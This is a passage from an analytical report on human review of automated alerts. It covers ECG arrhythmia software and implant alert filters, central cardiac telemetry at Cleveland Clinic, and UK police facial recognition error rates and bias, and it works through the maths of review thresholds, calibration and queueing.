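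The paper states that Johnson designed the study independently before receiving any fees, but its list of contributions also credits two company employees and one former employee with the design. The blind panels are the best protection against bias, since experts who didn't know who had marked a strip could hardly favour the company. The company stores the data and will refuse any request that involves a commercial interest, so a competitor can't check the result.

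### New software against old software with a technician

The experiment compared new software, DeepRhythmAI, on its own with older software plus a technician, so it did not isolate the effect of human review. Johnson and colleagues say the older software probably accounts for some of the technicians' misses. They could have separated the effect of the software from that of the technicians by giving another group of technicians DeepRhythmAI's flags.

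Such technicians would have removed some false alarms, but they might also have rejected real ones. DeepRhythmAI found about 222 of the 225 diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If a technician wrongly rejected only 5% of those 222, the number missed would rise from 3 to 14. When software already finds nearly everything, even a careful reviewer can easily lower sensitivity.

Tiredness and overload probably explain some of the technicians' misses too. The technicians were about 8 times as likely as the software to miss a diagnosis in recordings of one or two days, and about 18 times as likely in recordings of eight days or more. The increase would fit with attention fading over a long recording, although the margins of error for the two figures overlap. The technicians also had the advantage of knowing each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring.

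Technicians in 2026 may do better than those of 2016 to 2019, since many now work with neural networks as well. Technicians in the AMALFI trial checked the output of software that had scored slightly higher than the average cardiologist in an earlier test against a panel's labels. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* warns that this result shows software matching cardiologists under study conditions but doesn't establish that it is better in routine care.

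### The human who remains

According to Lund University's *AI is better than humans at analysing long-term ECG recordings*, the researchers wanted to know what would happen if doctors received reports directly from the software. This would remove the technician's check but keep the doctor's review. Software alone would do the flagging, as in the service that ProctorU withdrew, but the flags would go to a cardiologist, who is better placed to judge them than a busy lecturer. The cardiologist is also better qualified than the technician who used to check the flags, and has asked for the report.

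No one would check the data the software does not flag, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that no health professional would ever see large amounts of it. Under the old arrangement, the doctor also saw only selected episodes, but a technician had reviewed the rest.

The study also didn't examine doctors' decisions, so it doesn't show how long cardiologists would take to reject the extra false alarms, or how often they would accept one and prescribe a drug the patient didn't need. A doctor who found that three out of four flags for ventricular tachycardia were wrong might start checking them too quickly, a familiar problem in hospitals.

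### Watching hearts from a central room

Many hospital patients outside intensive care also wear heart monitors, which sound an alarm when the rhythm or rate crosses a limit. Busy nurses may miss these alarms, so technicians at Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, watch the signals day and night from a separate building. In 2016, the cardiologist Daniel Cantillon and his colleagues published a study in JAMA that covered 13 months of this work and 99,048 patients at four hospitals.

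One technician watched 48 patients, according to DeWaay and Steinberg, two physicians who reviewed the study. Divided evenly, that is 75 seconds an hour for each patient, so the technician has to rely on alarms. The technicians phoned the bedside nurse about a change, and if a patient seemed to be declining fast, they called the emergency team at the same time. Senior technicians helped during emergencies.

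The technicians sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, or about 17 a day for each unit. 2 Minute Medicine's *Off-site central monitoring of cardiac telemetry effective for non-critical patients* reports that 52% of these notifications were unrelated to the patient's rhythm or circulation, and that most of those concerned failed electrode connections. Notifications about failed connections are useful because a disconnected patient isn't being monitored, but they add to nurses' interruptions.

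Emergency teams attended 3,243 monitored patients, and 979 of these had a detectable change in rhythm or rate during the hour before. Healio's *Off-site central monitoring applying standardized cardiac telemetry safe, effective* (2016) reports that technicians gave proper notice in 772 of those 979 cases (79%) and missed 176 (18%). In 16 cases the alarm coincided with the call to the emergency team, and in 15 the notification process failed.

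An earlier study of traditional monitoring found that staff accurately detected only 56% of cardiac arrests. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 79%, which covers warnings before all kinds of emergency.

The hospitals recorded 126 cardiac arrests in the 13 months before the change and 122 in the 13 months after. With numbers this small, the true rate could have fallen or risen by about a quarter. The study had no control group, and the hospitals also introduced stricter rules about which patients to monitor, so any effect could have come from the rules. Sources differ on whether the central room opened at the start of the study or was already running, in which case the comparison tests only the rules.

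Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* reports that technicians directly warned the emergency team about 105 patients. Of these, 27 had a cardiac arrest, and the team revived 25 of them (93%). Cantillon contrasts this with a national survival rate of about 24%, but a revived patient may still die later, and technicians had seen trouble coming in these 27. The rate of 27 arrests among 105 urgent warnings is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to rush to a patient.

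### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when people become less responsive after hearing many alarms that need no action. They may respond slowly, turn the alarms down or stop noticing them. It leads to the opposite mistake from automation bias, because the reviewer trusts the machine too little.

In earlier studies of ordinary hospital monitoring, more than 90% of alarms had no immediate clinical relevance, according to Medical Xpress' *Study examines use of off-site monitoring of cardiac telemetry and clinical outcomes* (2016). Cantillon, Burkle and colleagues (2019), in *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring*, cite a study of low-risk patients with chest pain in which monitors sounded an average of 4.7 alarms per patient per hour. Monitoring changed treatment for 0.2% of the patients. At that alarm rate, a technician watching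 48 patients would hear an alarm every 16 seconds on average.

A central room that filters alarms can also generate them. Cleveland Clinic's *Raising the Alarm on Rising CMU Notifications* describes a hospital unit that still received an average of 820 notifications a month in late 2023, or about 27 a day, after its staff had cut the number by 21%.

Another remedy is to monitor fewer people. After Cleveland Clinic made doctors give a standard reason for monitoring, the number of monitored patients fell by about 15%. But it isn't always obvious who can safely go unmonitored. Cantillon and colleagues found that patients with blood clots in the legs or lungs, whom the American guidelines didn't list as needing a monitor, had one of the highest rates of emergency calls (6.9%, compared with 1.3% for patients recovering from heart surgery). Part of the difference may be that specialised heart wards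 handle many problems without calling the emergency team.

### Software that hides false alerts

Doctors can also implant a small monitor under the skin to record for up to three years. The implant flags possible arrhythmias and sends them to a clinic. A study cited in *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders* found that between 46% and 86% of these transmissions are false, depending on why the patient has the implant. Manufacturers now run a second program on their servers that rejects flags before the clinic sees them, a job that exam companies give to a human reviewer.

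*Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor* (Birgersdotter-Green, Ojeda and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter against several days of conventional ECG that an independent laboratory had labelled. Abbott makes the implant and employs some of the researchers. The implant flagged atrial fibrillation 1,256 times, and 1,004 of those flags were correct. The filter kept all the correct flags and removed 183 of the 252 false ones (72.6%), which raised precision from 80% to 94%.

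The filter lost none of the 1,004 real flags, but those flags came from only 39 patients. If one patient's episodes tend to look alike, the number of patients is more informative than the number of flags, and the filter could still hide every episode in up to 9% of such patients. The gain was also smaller when counted by patient. The implant had flagged 16 people without atrial fibrillation, and the filter removed every flag for five of them.

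Other filters do lose some real episodes. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* reports that manufacturers' programs removed 41.6% to 72.6% of false alerts with a sensitivity of 95.6% to 99.4%. At 95.6%, a clinic would lose 44 of every 1,000 real episodes, though a patient with frequent episodes would probably still get a diagnosis from the others. The paper also tests a new model for pacemakers and defibrillators. On data from one outside centre, the model could have cut the workload by 92% without losing a real episode if staff trusted only its most confident decisions and checked the rest themselves.

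Results from everyday clinics are harder to interpret. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) followed 445 patients in Scotland before and after four hospitals switched on a filter made by Medtronic. Staff had to view 41% fewer alerts afterward (2,509, down from 4,261). The filter hid only 1,007 alerts, so it can't account for the whole drop of 1,752.

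Part of the remaining drop in alerts may be because the second period was shorter than reported. The researchers describe twelve months of monitoring after the filter started on 25 May 2025, but their article appeared eleven months later, on 22 April 2026. Ten months at the old rate would have produced about 3,550 alerts, close to the 3,516 that the implants sent in the second period. The share of those alerts that the filter removed, 28.6%, is therefore the safer estimate of its effect. At 11 to 13 minutes per alert, the filter saved staff roughly 185 to 218 hours.

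The Scottish researchers did not check whether any of the 1,007 hidden alerts were real or what happened to the patients. Medtronic's filter always lets some alerts through, including those for atrial fibrillation lasting more than an hour and those that coincide with symptoms. A cardiologist could read a random sample of 100 hidden alerts in about 20 hours, at 12 minutes each, which is a small part of the time saved over a year.

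More than 90% of the alerts in Scotland came from 7% of the patients. If many of those alerts were false, adjusting those patients' implants, about 30 in all, might have reduced the workload more than the filter did.

### Do the same conditions hold for exams and cameras?

Heart software had several advantages that other monitoring systems lack. The critical rhythms have fairly exact definitions, such as a pause of 3.5 seconds, and the evidence for them is in the recording. DeepRhythmAI's developers could train it on tens of thousands of labelled strips, and experts could settle what a disputed strip showed, which they could not do for the meaning of a student's sideways glance. Heart rhythms also don't change to escape detection, unlike the behaviour of the cheaters at Twente.

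The software also had many chances to catch each case. Someone with frequent atrial fibrillation may have dozens of episodes in two weeks, and one correct flag is enough for a diagnosis. Software that monitors cameras for guns may have only one chance, because a gun may be visible just once, for a few seconds.

Critical rhythms were also common. Doctors had chosen these patients because something seemed wrong, and each critical arrhythmia affected about 4.5% of them on average. If each were a tenth as common, the software's average precision would drop from 71% to about 19%, even if its sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same. Guns in schools are far rarer than that, and without Omnilert's reviewers, Baltimore County's schools would have received 25 times as many alerts.

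A false alarm takes some of a cardiologist's time, but the doctor can order another test before treating anyone. Police who receive an unchecked image of a gun have no comparable chance to verify it before acting. The case for removing reviewers is therefore weakest where an alert leads directly to the use of force, even if the software is very sensitive.

Plagiarism detection in exams comes closer to meeting the conditions, because a trained examiner can judge the matching texts without knowing how the student behaved on camera. Sending those flags directly to the examiner might work as well as sending them through a proctor first. An exam company couldn't repeat the heart study for hidden phones and notes, because a panel of experts can't label what the camera never recorded, so the company would need to run the test with people it had asked to cheat.

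## Facial recognition: why better software leaves harder errors for reviewers

Police who scan crowds with facial recognition have an officer check the software's alerts, because an unchecked alert could lead straight to an arrest. False alerts have become rare as the software has improved. Those that remain tend to involve people who look very alike, so they are the hardest for the officer to notice.

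### From a face in the crowd to a stop

In live facial recognition, software compares the faces that pass a camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. It converts each face into numbers and scores its similarity to every face on the list. If a score reaches the threshold, the software raises an alert. The score is not a probability, so 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance that the faces belong to the same person. An officer then compares the two images and decides whether colleagues should approach the person. If a face matches nobody on the list, the software immediately deletes the data for that face, according to the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a summary of a ruling on London's Metropolitan Police (the Met).

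Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes an alert in Victoria, central London, where police were using a watchlist of about 17,000 people. An officer in a control van received the alert, and other officers approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

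Police also use retrospective facial recognition. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software searches stored custody photographs. Reviewers have more time than they do in the street, but they may get a long list of candidates, at most one of whom is the right person.

### What the 801 volunteers saw

The volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues accepted more than twice as many false matches in the highest band of similarity scores as in the lowest. To set the bands, the researchers ran four commercial programs on passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people. For each program, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million pairs of different people. These four thresholds form the boundaries of three bands. The rates are false match rates, measured per pair of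 photographs, whereas a live system's false positive rate is measured per person passing the camera.

From each band, the researchers took the three pairs of different people that a program had scored as most alike. They added three pairs of images of the same person on different days. Each volunteer judged one program's 12 pairs on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

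| Share of false matches that volunteers accepted | Program A | Program B | Program C | Program D | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower band (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% | 8.5% |
| Medium band (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Higher band (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 16% | 24% | 29% | 17% | 21% |

Most of these percentages come from two published statistics, d′ and c. d′ measures how well the volunteers could tell the two kinds of pair apart, and c measures how reluctant they were to answer "same". The share of false matches accepted is Φ(−c − d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Across all programs, d′ fell from 1.81 in the lower band to 1.24 in the higher band, and c fell from 0.46 to 0.18.

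The volunteers may have kept the same standard throughout, with c falling because more of the false pairs in the higher band met it. This is a simpler explanation than the one Edakoth and colleagues give, that the volunteers applied a less cautious standard to that band, because the pairs came in random order and nobody told the volunteers which band a pair belonged to. The volunteers' detection rate fell from about 91% to 79%. The researchers write that it dropped by more than half, but it was the error rate that more than doubled.

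Review also introduced errors, because the volunteers accepted only 67% of the pairs that really showed the same person. They would have let about a third of correctly matched people go.

### Why the total can fall while review gets worse

A stricter threshold removes the false matches with the lowest scores, which a person would generally reject too. Suppose software compares a million pairs of different people. At the loosest threshold it produces 1,000 false matches, with 900 in the lower band, 90 in the medium band, nine in the higher band and one above all three. The next table uses the volunteers' error rates and the pessimistic assumption that reviewers always accept the match above all three bands.

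| Threshold set to a false match rate of | False matches | Accepted by reviewers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 89 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 12 | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 3 | 29% |

When the threshold rises from the loosest setting to the strictest, the share of false matches that reviewers catch falls from 91% to 71%, but the number they miss also falls, from 89 to three. Even if they accepted all ten false matches at the strictest threshold, that would be far fewer than the 89 they accept at the loosest. Every false match that passes a strict threshold would also pass a looser one, so raising the threshold can't increase the number that reviewers miss unless it changes how they behave.

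A reviewer who rarely sees a false match may stop looking for them because of automation bias, or may overlook one because rare targets are easy to miss. A stricter threshold also makes the software miss more of the people it is supposed to find, but this effect is smaller with better software. All four programs in the experiment missed no more than about 1% of true matches at every threshold tested, so their operators have little reason to choose a loose one. With a strict threshold, reviewers receive few false matches, and nearly all of them are difficult. An agency that has measured how many errors its reviewers catch should therefore measure again after it changes the software or the threshold.

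The differences between programs could matter as much. All four were about equally accurate, but in the higher band the volunteers accepted nearly twice as many of program C's false matches as program A's. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider how well people can catch a program's errors, as well as how many it makes. The advice is sensible, but the ranking of these four programs is uncertain. About 200 people judged each program's pairs, but each program had only three false pairs in each band, so one unusual pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference between two programs.

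The experiment's error rates may be higher or lower than those in police work. The volunteers had no training, and the researchers had chosen the most similar pairs in each band, so trained officers looking at typical pairs would probably do better. But the photographs were sharp and evenly lit, there was no time limit, and nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers suspicious. The volunteers also never saw the software's decision, so the experiment could not measure automation bias. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people overrode correct decisions by software or failed to catch its errors, especially when the images were poor.

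### Ten false alerts in London

The Met's software raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, a precision of 99.5%, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Reuters reports that the software scanned more than 3 million faces, so roughly one face in 300,000 led to a false alert and one in 1,500 to a true one.

The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, had tested the software for the Met and South Wales Police. ID Tech, a trade publication, reports that the laboratory found a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false match at a threshold of 0.6. At that rate, 3 million faces would have produced about 500 false alerts instead of ten. If the Met used a stricter threshold, that might explain much of the difference. POST gives the Met's threshold as 0.6, but Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement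 facial recognition* reports that the laboratory recommends 0.64 and that the Home Office has adopted that figure.

The ten false alerts are a small test of human review. Police did not stop four of the people and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. If officers left the four alone because they could see from the images that the match was wrong, review caught 40% of the false alerts and let 60% through (95% confidence interval 26% to 88%). But officers may have doubted some of the other six matches too and approached those people anyway, since a short conversation can settle the question.

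A poor result would not be surprising. Checking 3 million faces against a watchlist of 17,000 people takes about 51 billion comparisons, which puts the false alert rate at about one in 5 billion. The Met's lists vary in length, but even if the list were a tenth as long, the rate would be 500 times lower than at the strictest threshold in the experiment. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse at such strict settings. Officers also see about 200 true alerts for every false one, whereas the volunteers saw three false matches for every true one.

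No arrest followed a false alert that year, and the Met made 962 arrests after its deployments. If each arrest came from an alert, 47% of the true alerts led to an arrest, but some arrests may not have come from alerts. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that police in Suffolk counted two arrests during an operation that produced no alerts. These figures do not measure how many wanted people passed the cameras unnoticed.

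### Who gets the false alerts

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts were for Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time if a third of the people scanned were Black, and about 5% of the time if half were. The result suggests a real difference unless the cameras were mostly in areas with very large Black populations. The software may not be the only cause, because a watchlist with many Black people on it gives Black passers-by more potential lookalikes.

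In the 2023 tests, false positive rates did not differ significantly by race, age or sex at thresholds of 0.6 or above, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. ID Tech reports that Black people were significantly more likely to be falsely matched than Asian or white people at 0.58 and below. Strict thresholds leave so few false matches that a laboratory test may be unable to detect a difference between groups, and the Met's cameras scan thousands of times as many people as a laboratory can recruit. ID Tech therefore goes too far when it describes bias as completely eliminated at a stricter setting.

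### The wrong brother

The Met's best-known mistake happened before the year those figures cover. On 23 February 2024, its software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents.

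A brother is the kind of false match likely to pass a strict threshold. Comparing the photographs for longer might not have helped the officers, but Thompson's documents were evidence that did not depend on his face. Officers had some reason to check further, because a wanted man might carry his brother's papers. Still, someone who knows that nearly every alert is right will tend to doubt the documents before doubting the alert. A rule specifying which documents are enough to end a stop would protect people like Thompson better than an instruction to compare the faces carefully.

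### A threshold that went up and came down

British police forces use the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, for retrospective searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the database's search software, made by Cognitec. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. When the person was in the database and the researchers applied no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

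With a threshold, the results depended heavily on who the person was:

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person not in the database: searches returning a false match (threshold 0.8) | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Person in the database: searches finding the right match (threshold 0.9) | 91% | 98% | 87% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 9.9% of searches for Black women who weren't in the database, compared with 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9, it returned no false matches in the test, which removed the measured bias in false matches but made the software less likely to find Black people who were in the database. The laboratory did not test whether officers would have rejected the false matches. It points out that a retrospective search puts at risk the person whose custody photograph appears in the results, who may have had nothing to do with the crime.

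Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the change. A November 2026 police inspectorate report confirms the main points. The inspectors found that the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026).

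Whether the forces had a good case depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. If the higher threshold worked on police images as a threshold of 0.9 did in the laboratory, it would have kept about 92% of the true matches. In that case, at most about 15 in every 100 searches could have found the right person before the change, and at least 41 of the 56 that returned anyone returned only wrong people. But stills from security cameras are often much worse than laboratory photographs, and a blurred picture of the right person may score too low to pass, so the forces could have lost many good leads. They could find out by repeating searches from solved cases at both thresholds, but the inspectors found that forces often lacked the data to judge how effective their searches were.

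The lower threshold gives reviewers far more to check. Police made 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to POST. If 56% of them returned possible matches, officers would have had about 142,000 sets of results to review, compared with about 35,000 if 14% did.

The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* relies on training and officers' checks to catch the errors. The inspectors' findings make that reliance hard to accept. Nearly two-thirds of the database users who answered a Home Office survey couldn't recall any facial recognition training in the past year, and about a third of officers didn't know that a match doesn't count as legal evidence of identity. Some investigators acted on a match without corroborating it. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches, but 22 forces submitted incomplete figures or none, and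 seven had no auditor, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a retrospective facial recognition search wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. They held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, so a human check took place but did not catch the error. The force also told him in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed. Asking him where he was at the time of the burglary could have helped more than a second visual comparison.

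The government has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia. The new software showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests and should produce fewer false matches. But officers may find the remaining ones harder to recognise, so training and corroboration will be at least as important as they are now.

### The police, their critics and the law

The police argue that live facial recognition finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss, with very few mistakes. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of the force's 962 facial recognition arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Greater Manchester Police report one misidentification in more than a million scans. These results are impressive, but we can't tell from arrest totals alone how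 many of the same people officers would have found by other means, or at what cost.

Critics object to the scanning itself as well as the error rate. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, calls the cameras a mass surveillance tool and says that most of the people they flagged were not wanted for arrest. It also argues that scanning everyone treats the public as suspects and may discourage people from protesting. Better software and better review would not resolve that objection, because the police scan the innocent majority even if nobody is wrongly stopped. The Met replies that it deletes their data immediately, but how much weight to give such a brief intrusion is a political judgement.

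Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the group's director, challenged the Met's policy in court and lost on 21 April 2026. The High Court held that the policy sets clear enough limits on officers' discretion over whom they may look for and where. The ruling was narrow because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the police's equality duty, and the judges declined to consider expert evidence on how well the technology works. Page argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026) that this narrow framing left significant questions open. Starkey reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (2026) that the claimants planned to appeal.

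Britain still has no comprehensive law on police facial recognition. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office proposed one that would require deployments to be proportionate and based on intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that, under the proposal, an independent regulator could pause deployments and forces would have to show from independent tests that their software does not discriminate. Big Brother Watch responded that codes of practice offer little accountability when police break them, and that the government should stop expanding the technology until the safeguards exist.

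Testing only the software would miss the mistakes made by the officers who check its matches. A regulator could measure those mistakes by planting false matches among the real ones, as Duolingo did with its proctors, and comparing how often officers accept the planted ones for people of different races.

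## Setting the threshold, ordering the queue and staffing it

British police chiefs raised the threshold for database searches to reduce false matches, then lowered it when forces complained about losing leads. To choose well between the two settings, they needed to weigh a lost lead against the harm to a wrongly suspected person. The calculation is short, but someone has to put a value on each kind of mistake.

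### When a flag is worth reviewing

Suppose that a case has a probability p of being a real event, and that reviewing it costs c. The reviewer accepts a share h of real flags and a share a of false ones. Catching a real event averts a loss of L, and a wrong finding does harm worth H. On average, a review gains phL by catching real events and loses (1−p)aH through wrong findings, on top of its cost. It is worth doing if

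phL > c + (1−p)aH

which rearranges to

p > (c + aH) / (hL + aH)

In the worked example of 10,000 exams, the reviewer accepted 90% of real flags and 10% of false ones. If a review costs $10, an undetected cheat costs $5,000 and a wrong finding costs $2,000, a flag is worth reviewing when the probability that it is real exceeds 210/4,700, or about 4.5%. These dollar figures are invented for illustration.

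The threshold here depends far more on the reviewer's accuracy than on the cost of the reviewer's time. If reviews were free, the threshold would fall only to 4.3%. It would be 0.7% with a reviewer who accepted 1% of false flags, and 11.6% with one who accepted 29%, as Duolingo's proctors did with planted flags under the revised guidelines. An operator that trains its reviewers well can therefore set a lower threshold.

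The threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed gun costs $5 million and a needless police response costs $20,000, the same reviewer should look at any image with more than about a 1 in 2,200 chance of showing a real gun, which supports the vendors' case for accepting many false flags.

The 4.5% bar applies to each case in the queue, not to the average. In the worked example, 14% of flagged sessions involved misconduct, but those that only just reached the threshold might have had a 1% chance of it. The company would do better to leave those out.

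There is also an upper limit. Acting on a flag without any review gains pL and loses (1−p)H. Review beats this only if

p < ((1−a)H − c) / ((1−h)L + (1−a)H)

which is 78% in the exam example. Above that, the real cases a reviewer wrongly rejects cost more than the false ones the reviewer removes. The same reasoning supports sending the heart software's flags straight to a cardiologist. If a wrong finding did $20,000 of harm instead of $2,000, the upper limit would rise to 97%.

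Many exam boards would refuse to punish anyone without a human decision, however high the probability of cheating, and they may be right to treat that as a matter of principle. But a board still has to choose a threshold, and its choice implies a judgment about how bad different mistakes are, even if it declines to state one.

### Calibrated scores

The calculation requires a probability, but many programs produce only a score. A score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 5% of the cases that score 5% are real. Operators shouldn't read facial recognition scores, or the 90% that Omnilert allegedly gave a bag of crisps, as probabilities.

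Reviews can lose money when scores are poorly calibrated. Exam sessions that score 5% are above the 4.5% threshold, but if only 1% of them involve cheating, each review loses about $163 on average, mostly because of wrong findings.

An operator can calibrate scores by grouping past cases by score and counting how many in each group were real. This works only if the recorded outcomes are right, and reviewers who defer to the software will make its scores look more accurate than they are. The operator also can't calibrate scores below the threshold if nobody has reviewed those cases.

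Calibration can go out of date as well. If monitoring deters half the cheats and the rest behave as before, the odds of cheating halve for every session. A score that used to mean a 4.5% chance of cheating now means about 2.3%.

### How staffing affects delay

Suppose 60 flags an hour arrive at random and each takes an average of two minutes to review. Two reviewers can complete 60 reviews an hour, but the queue would still tend to grow without limit, because flags sometimes arrive in bunches and reviewers can't use quiet spells to work ahead.

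With more reviewers, the wait depends on the chance C that all of them are busy when a flag arrives. If λ flags arrive per minute, each of r reviewers completes μ reviews per minute, and review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), then

mean wait = C / (rμ − λ)

chance of waiting longer than t minutes = C × e^(−(rμ − λ)t)

The Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out C for telephone exchanges. Writing A for λ/μ,

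C = B / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(r−1)/(r−1)! + B), where B = (A^r / r!) × r / (r − A)

Here A is 2. With three reviewers, B is 4 and C is 4/9, so 44% of new flags arrive when all three are busy.

| Reviewers | Share of time each is busy | Chance that all are busy | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | – | No limit | – |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 53 seconds | 27% |
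| 4 | 50% | 17% | 10 seconds | 6% |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 2 seconds | 1% |

If four reviewers are idle half the time, removing one makes the average wait five times as long. Lowering the threshold can also lengthen the wait sharply because it produces more flags. With three reviewers, a 25% increase in flags raises the average wait from 53 seconds to nearly three minutes.

These waits end when the review starts, and the review takes another two minutes. Extra staff can't shorten the review, so a service that promises an answer within a minute, as ShotSpotter does, needs much faster reviews as well as enough reviewers.

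Large teams cope better than small ones when flags arrive in bunches. If two schools' three-person teams each handle 60 flags an hour, merging them into one team of six cuts the mean wait from 53 seconds to 17 with no new hires. The central rooms that ZeroEyes and Cleveland Clinic use have this advantage.

Actual waits could be shorter or longer than those in the table. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean waits would be roughly half as long. Flags that come in bursts, such as gunshot alerts on New Year's Eve, would make waits longer. A company with 48 hours to review an exam is hardly affected by short bursts and mainly needs enough reviewers to get through each day's total.

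### Which flag to open first

Reviewers should open alerts in an order that reflects how likely each event is, how serious it would be and how much is lost by waiting. Opening them in the order they arrive is simple, but a possible gun could then wait behind a dozen harmless alerts. Sorting by probability alone puts a near-certain minor violation ahead of a less likely emergency.

A useful rule is to divide the expected cost of each minute of delay by the minutes the review will take, and open the flag with the highest result first. Suppose flag A has a 10% chance of being real, would cost $120 per minute of delay if it were, and takes six minutes to review. Its expected cost of delay is $12 a minute. Flag B has a 30% chance of being real, would cost $20 per minute if it were, and takes one minute to review, so its expected cost is $6 a minute. Reviewing A first makes B wait six minutes at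 an expected cost of $36, while reviewing B first makes A wait one minute at an expected cost of $12. B should therefore go first, even though each minute of delay costs less.

Alerts can become more urgent as a deadline approaches. For example, a suspicious exam recording can wait with almost no harm until shortly before the certificate goes out, when it needs urgent review.

If reviewers always take the highest-ranked flag first, some low-priority flags may never be reviewed. An operator can prevent this by raising a flag's priority as it ages, or by reserving every tenth review for the oldest flag. Neither rule adds capacity, so if 95 flags arrive an hour and three reviewers can handle 90 in total, the backlog still grows by five an hour, and the operator has to hire someone or raise the threshold.

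The operator must also decide in advance what happens to a flag that nobody reads in time. Tilburg's economics school pardoned students whose cases were still waiting for review. That is a defensible default for exams, but a gun-detection company might prefer to forward unread alerts.

Hard cases should get a second reviewer, and the upper and lower limits calculated above help identify them. In the exam example, the first reviewer accepted about 122 flags, of which 59% were correct. A second review is worthwhile because 59% falls between the limits of 4.5% and 78%. A second reviewer with the same accuracy would clear about 45 of the 50 honest candidates and wrongly clear seven of the 72 cheats, raising precision from 59% to 93%. This would add only a fifth more reviews, because the 453 flags the first reviewer rejected would not be reviewed again.

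The gain depends on the second reviewer making different mistakes from the first. If the second reviewer recognised fewer than about 38% of the remaining false flags, the cheats missed would outweigh the honest candidates cleared. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

With calibrated scores, the company can limit second reviews to flags on which the reviewer and the software disagree. On the same figures, it should send accepted flags for a second review if their initial probability was below about 28%, and rejected flags if it was above about 30%. Whoever makes the final decision, everyone who received the original alert has to learn of it, as the cancelled alert at Kenwood High School showed.

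### Assigning cases when reviewers are scarce

Computer scientists study these choices under the name "learning to defer". Software decides a case when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes it to a human expert. In the simplest models, each human review has a fixed price, like the $10 in the exam example.

A fixed penalty for deferring a case to a human is unrealistic when reviewers are overloaded. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which uses content moderation as its main example, criticises earlier work for neglecting limited human capacity. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty depends on the current state of the system, so a case worth reviewing when experts are free may not be worth reviewing when they are busy. The paper also notes that an earlier benchmark assumed experts start on each admitted case immediately. With three reviewers and 60 flags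 an hour, that assumption would be wrong 44% of the time.

The threshold formula can account for this. Suppose the exam company's backlog is so long that each extra review displaces the review of an average flag, which has a 14% chance of being real. The displaced review would have been worth about $444. Adding this to the $10 cost raises the threshold from 4.5% to 14%, so a case must be at least as likely to be real as the one it displaces.

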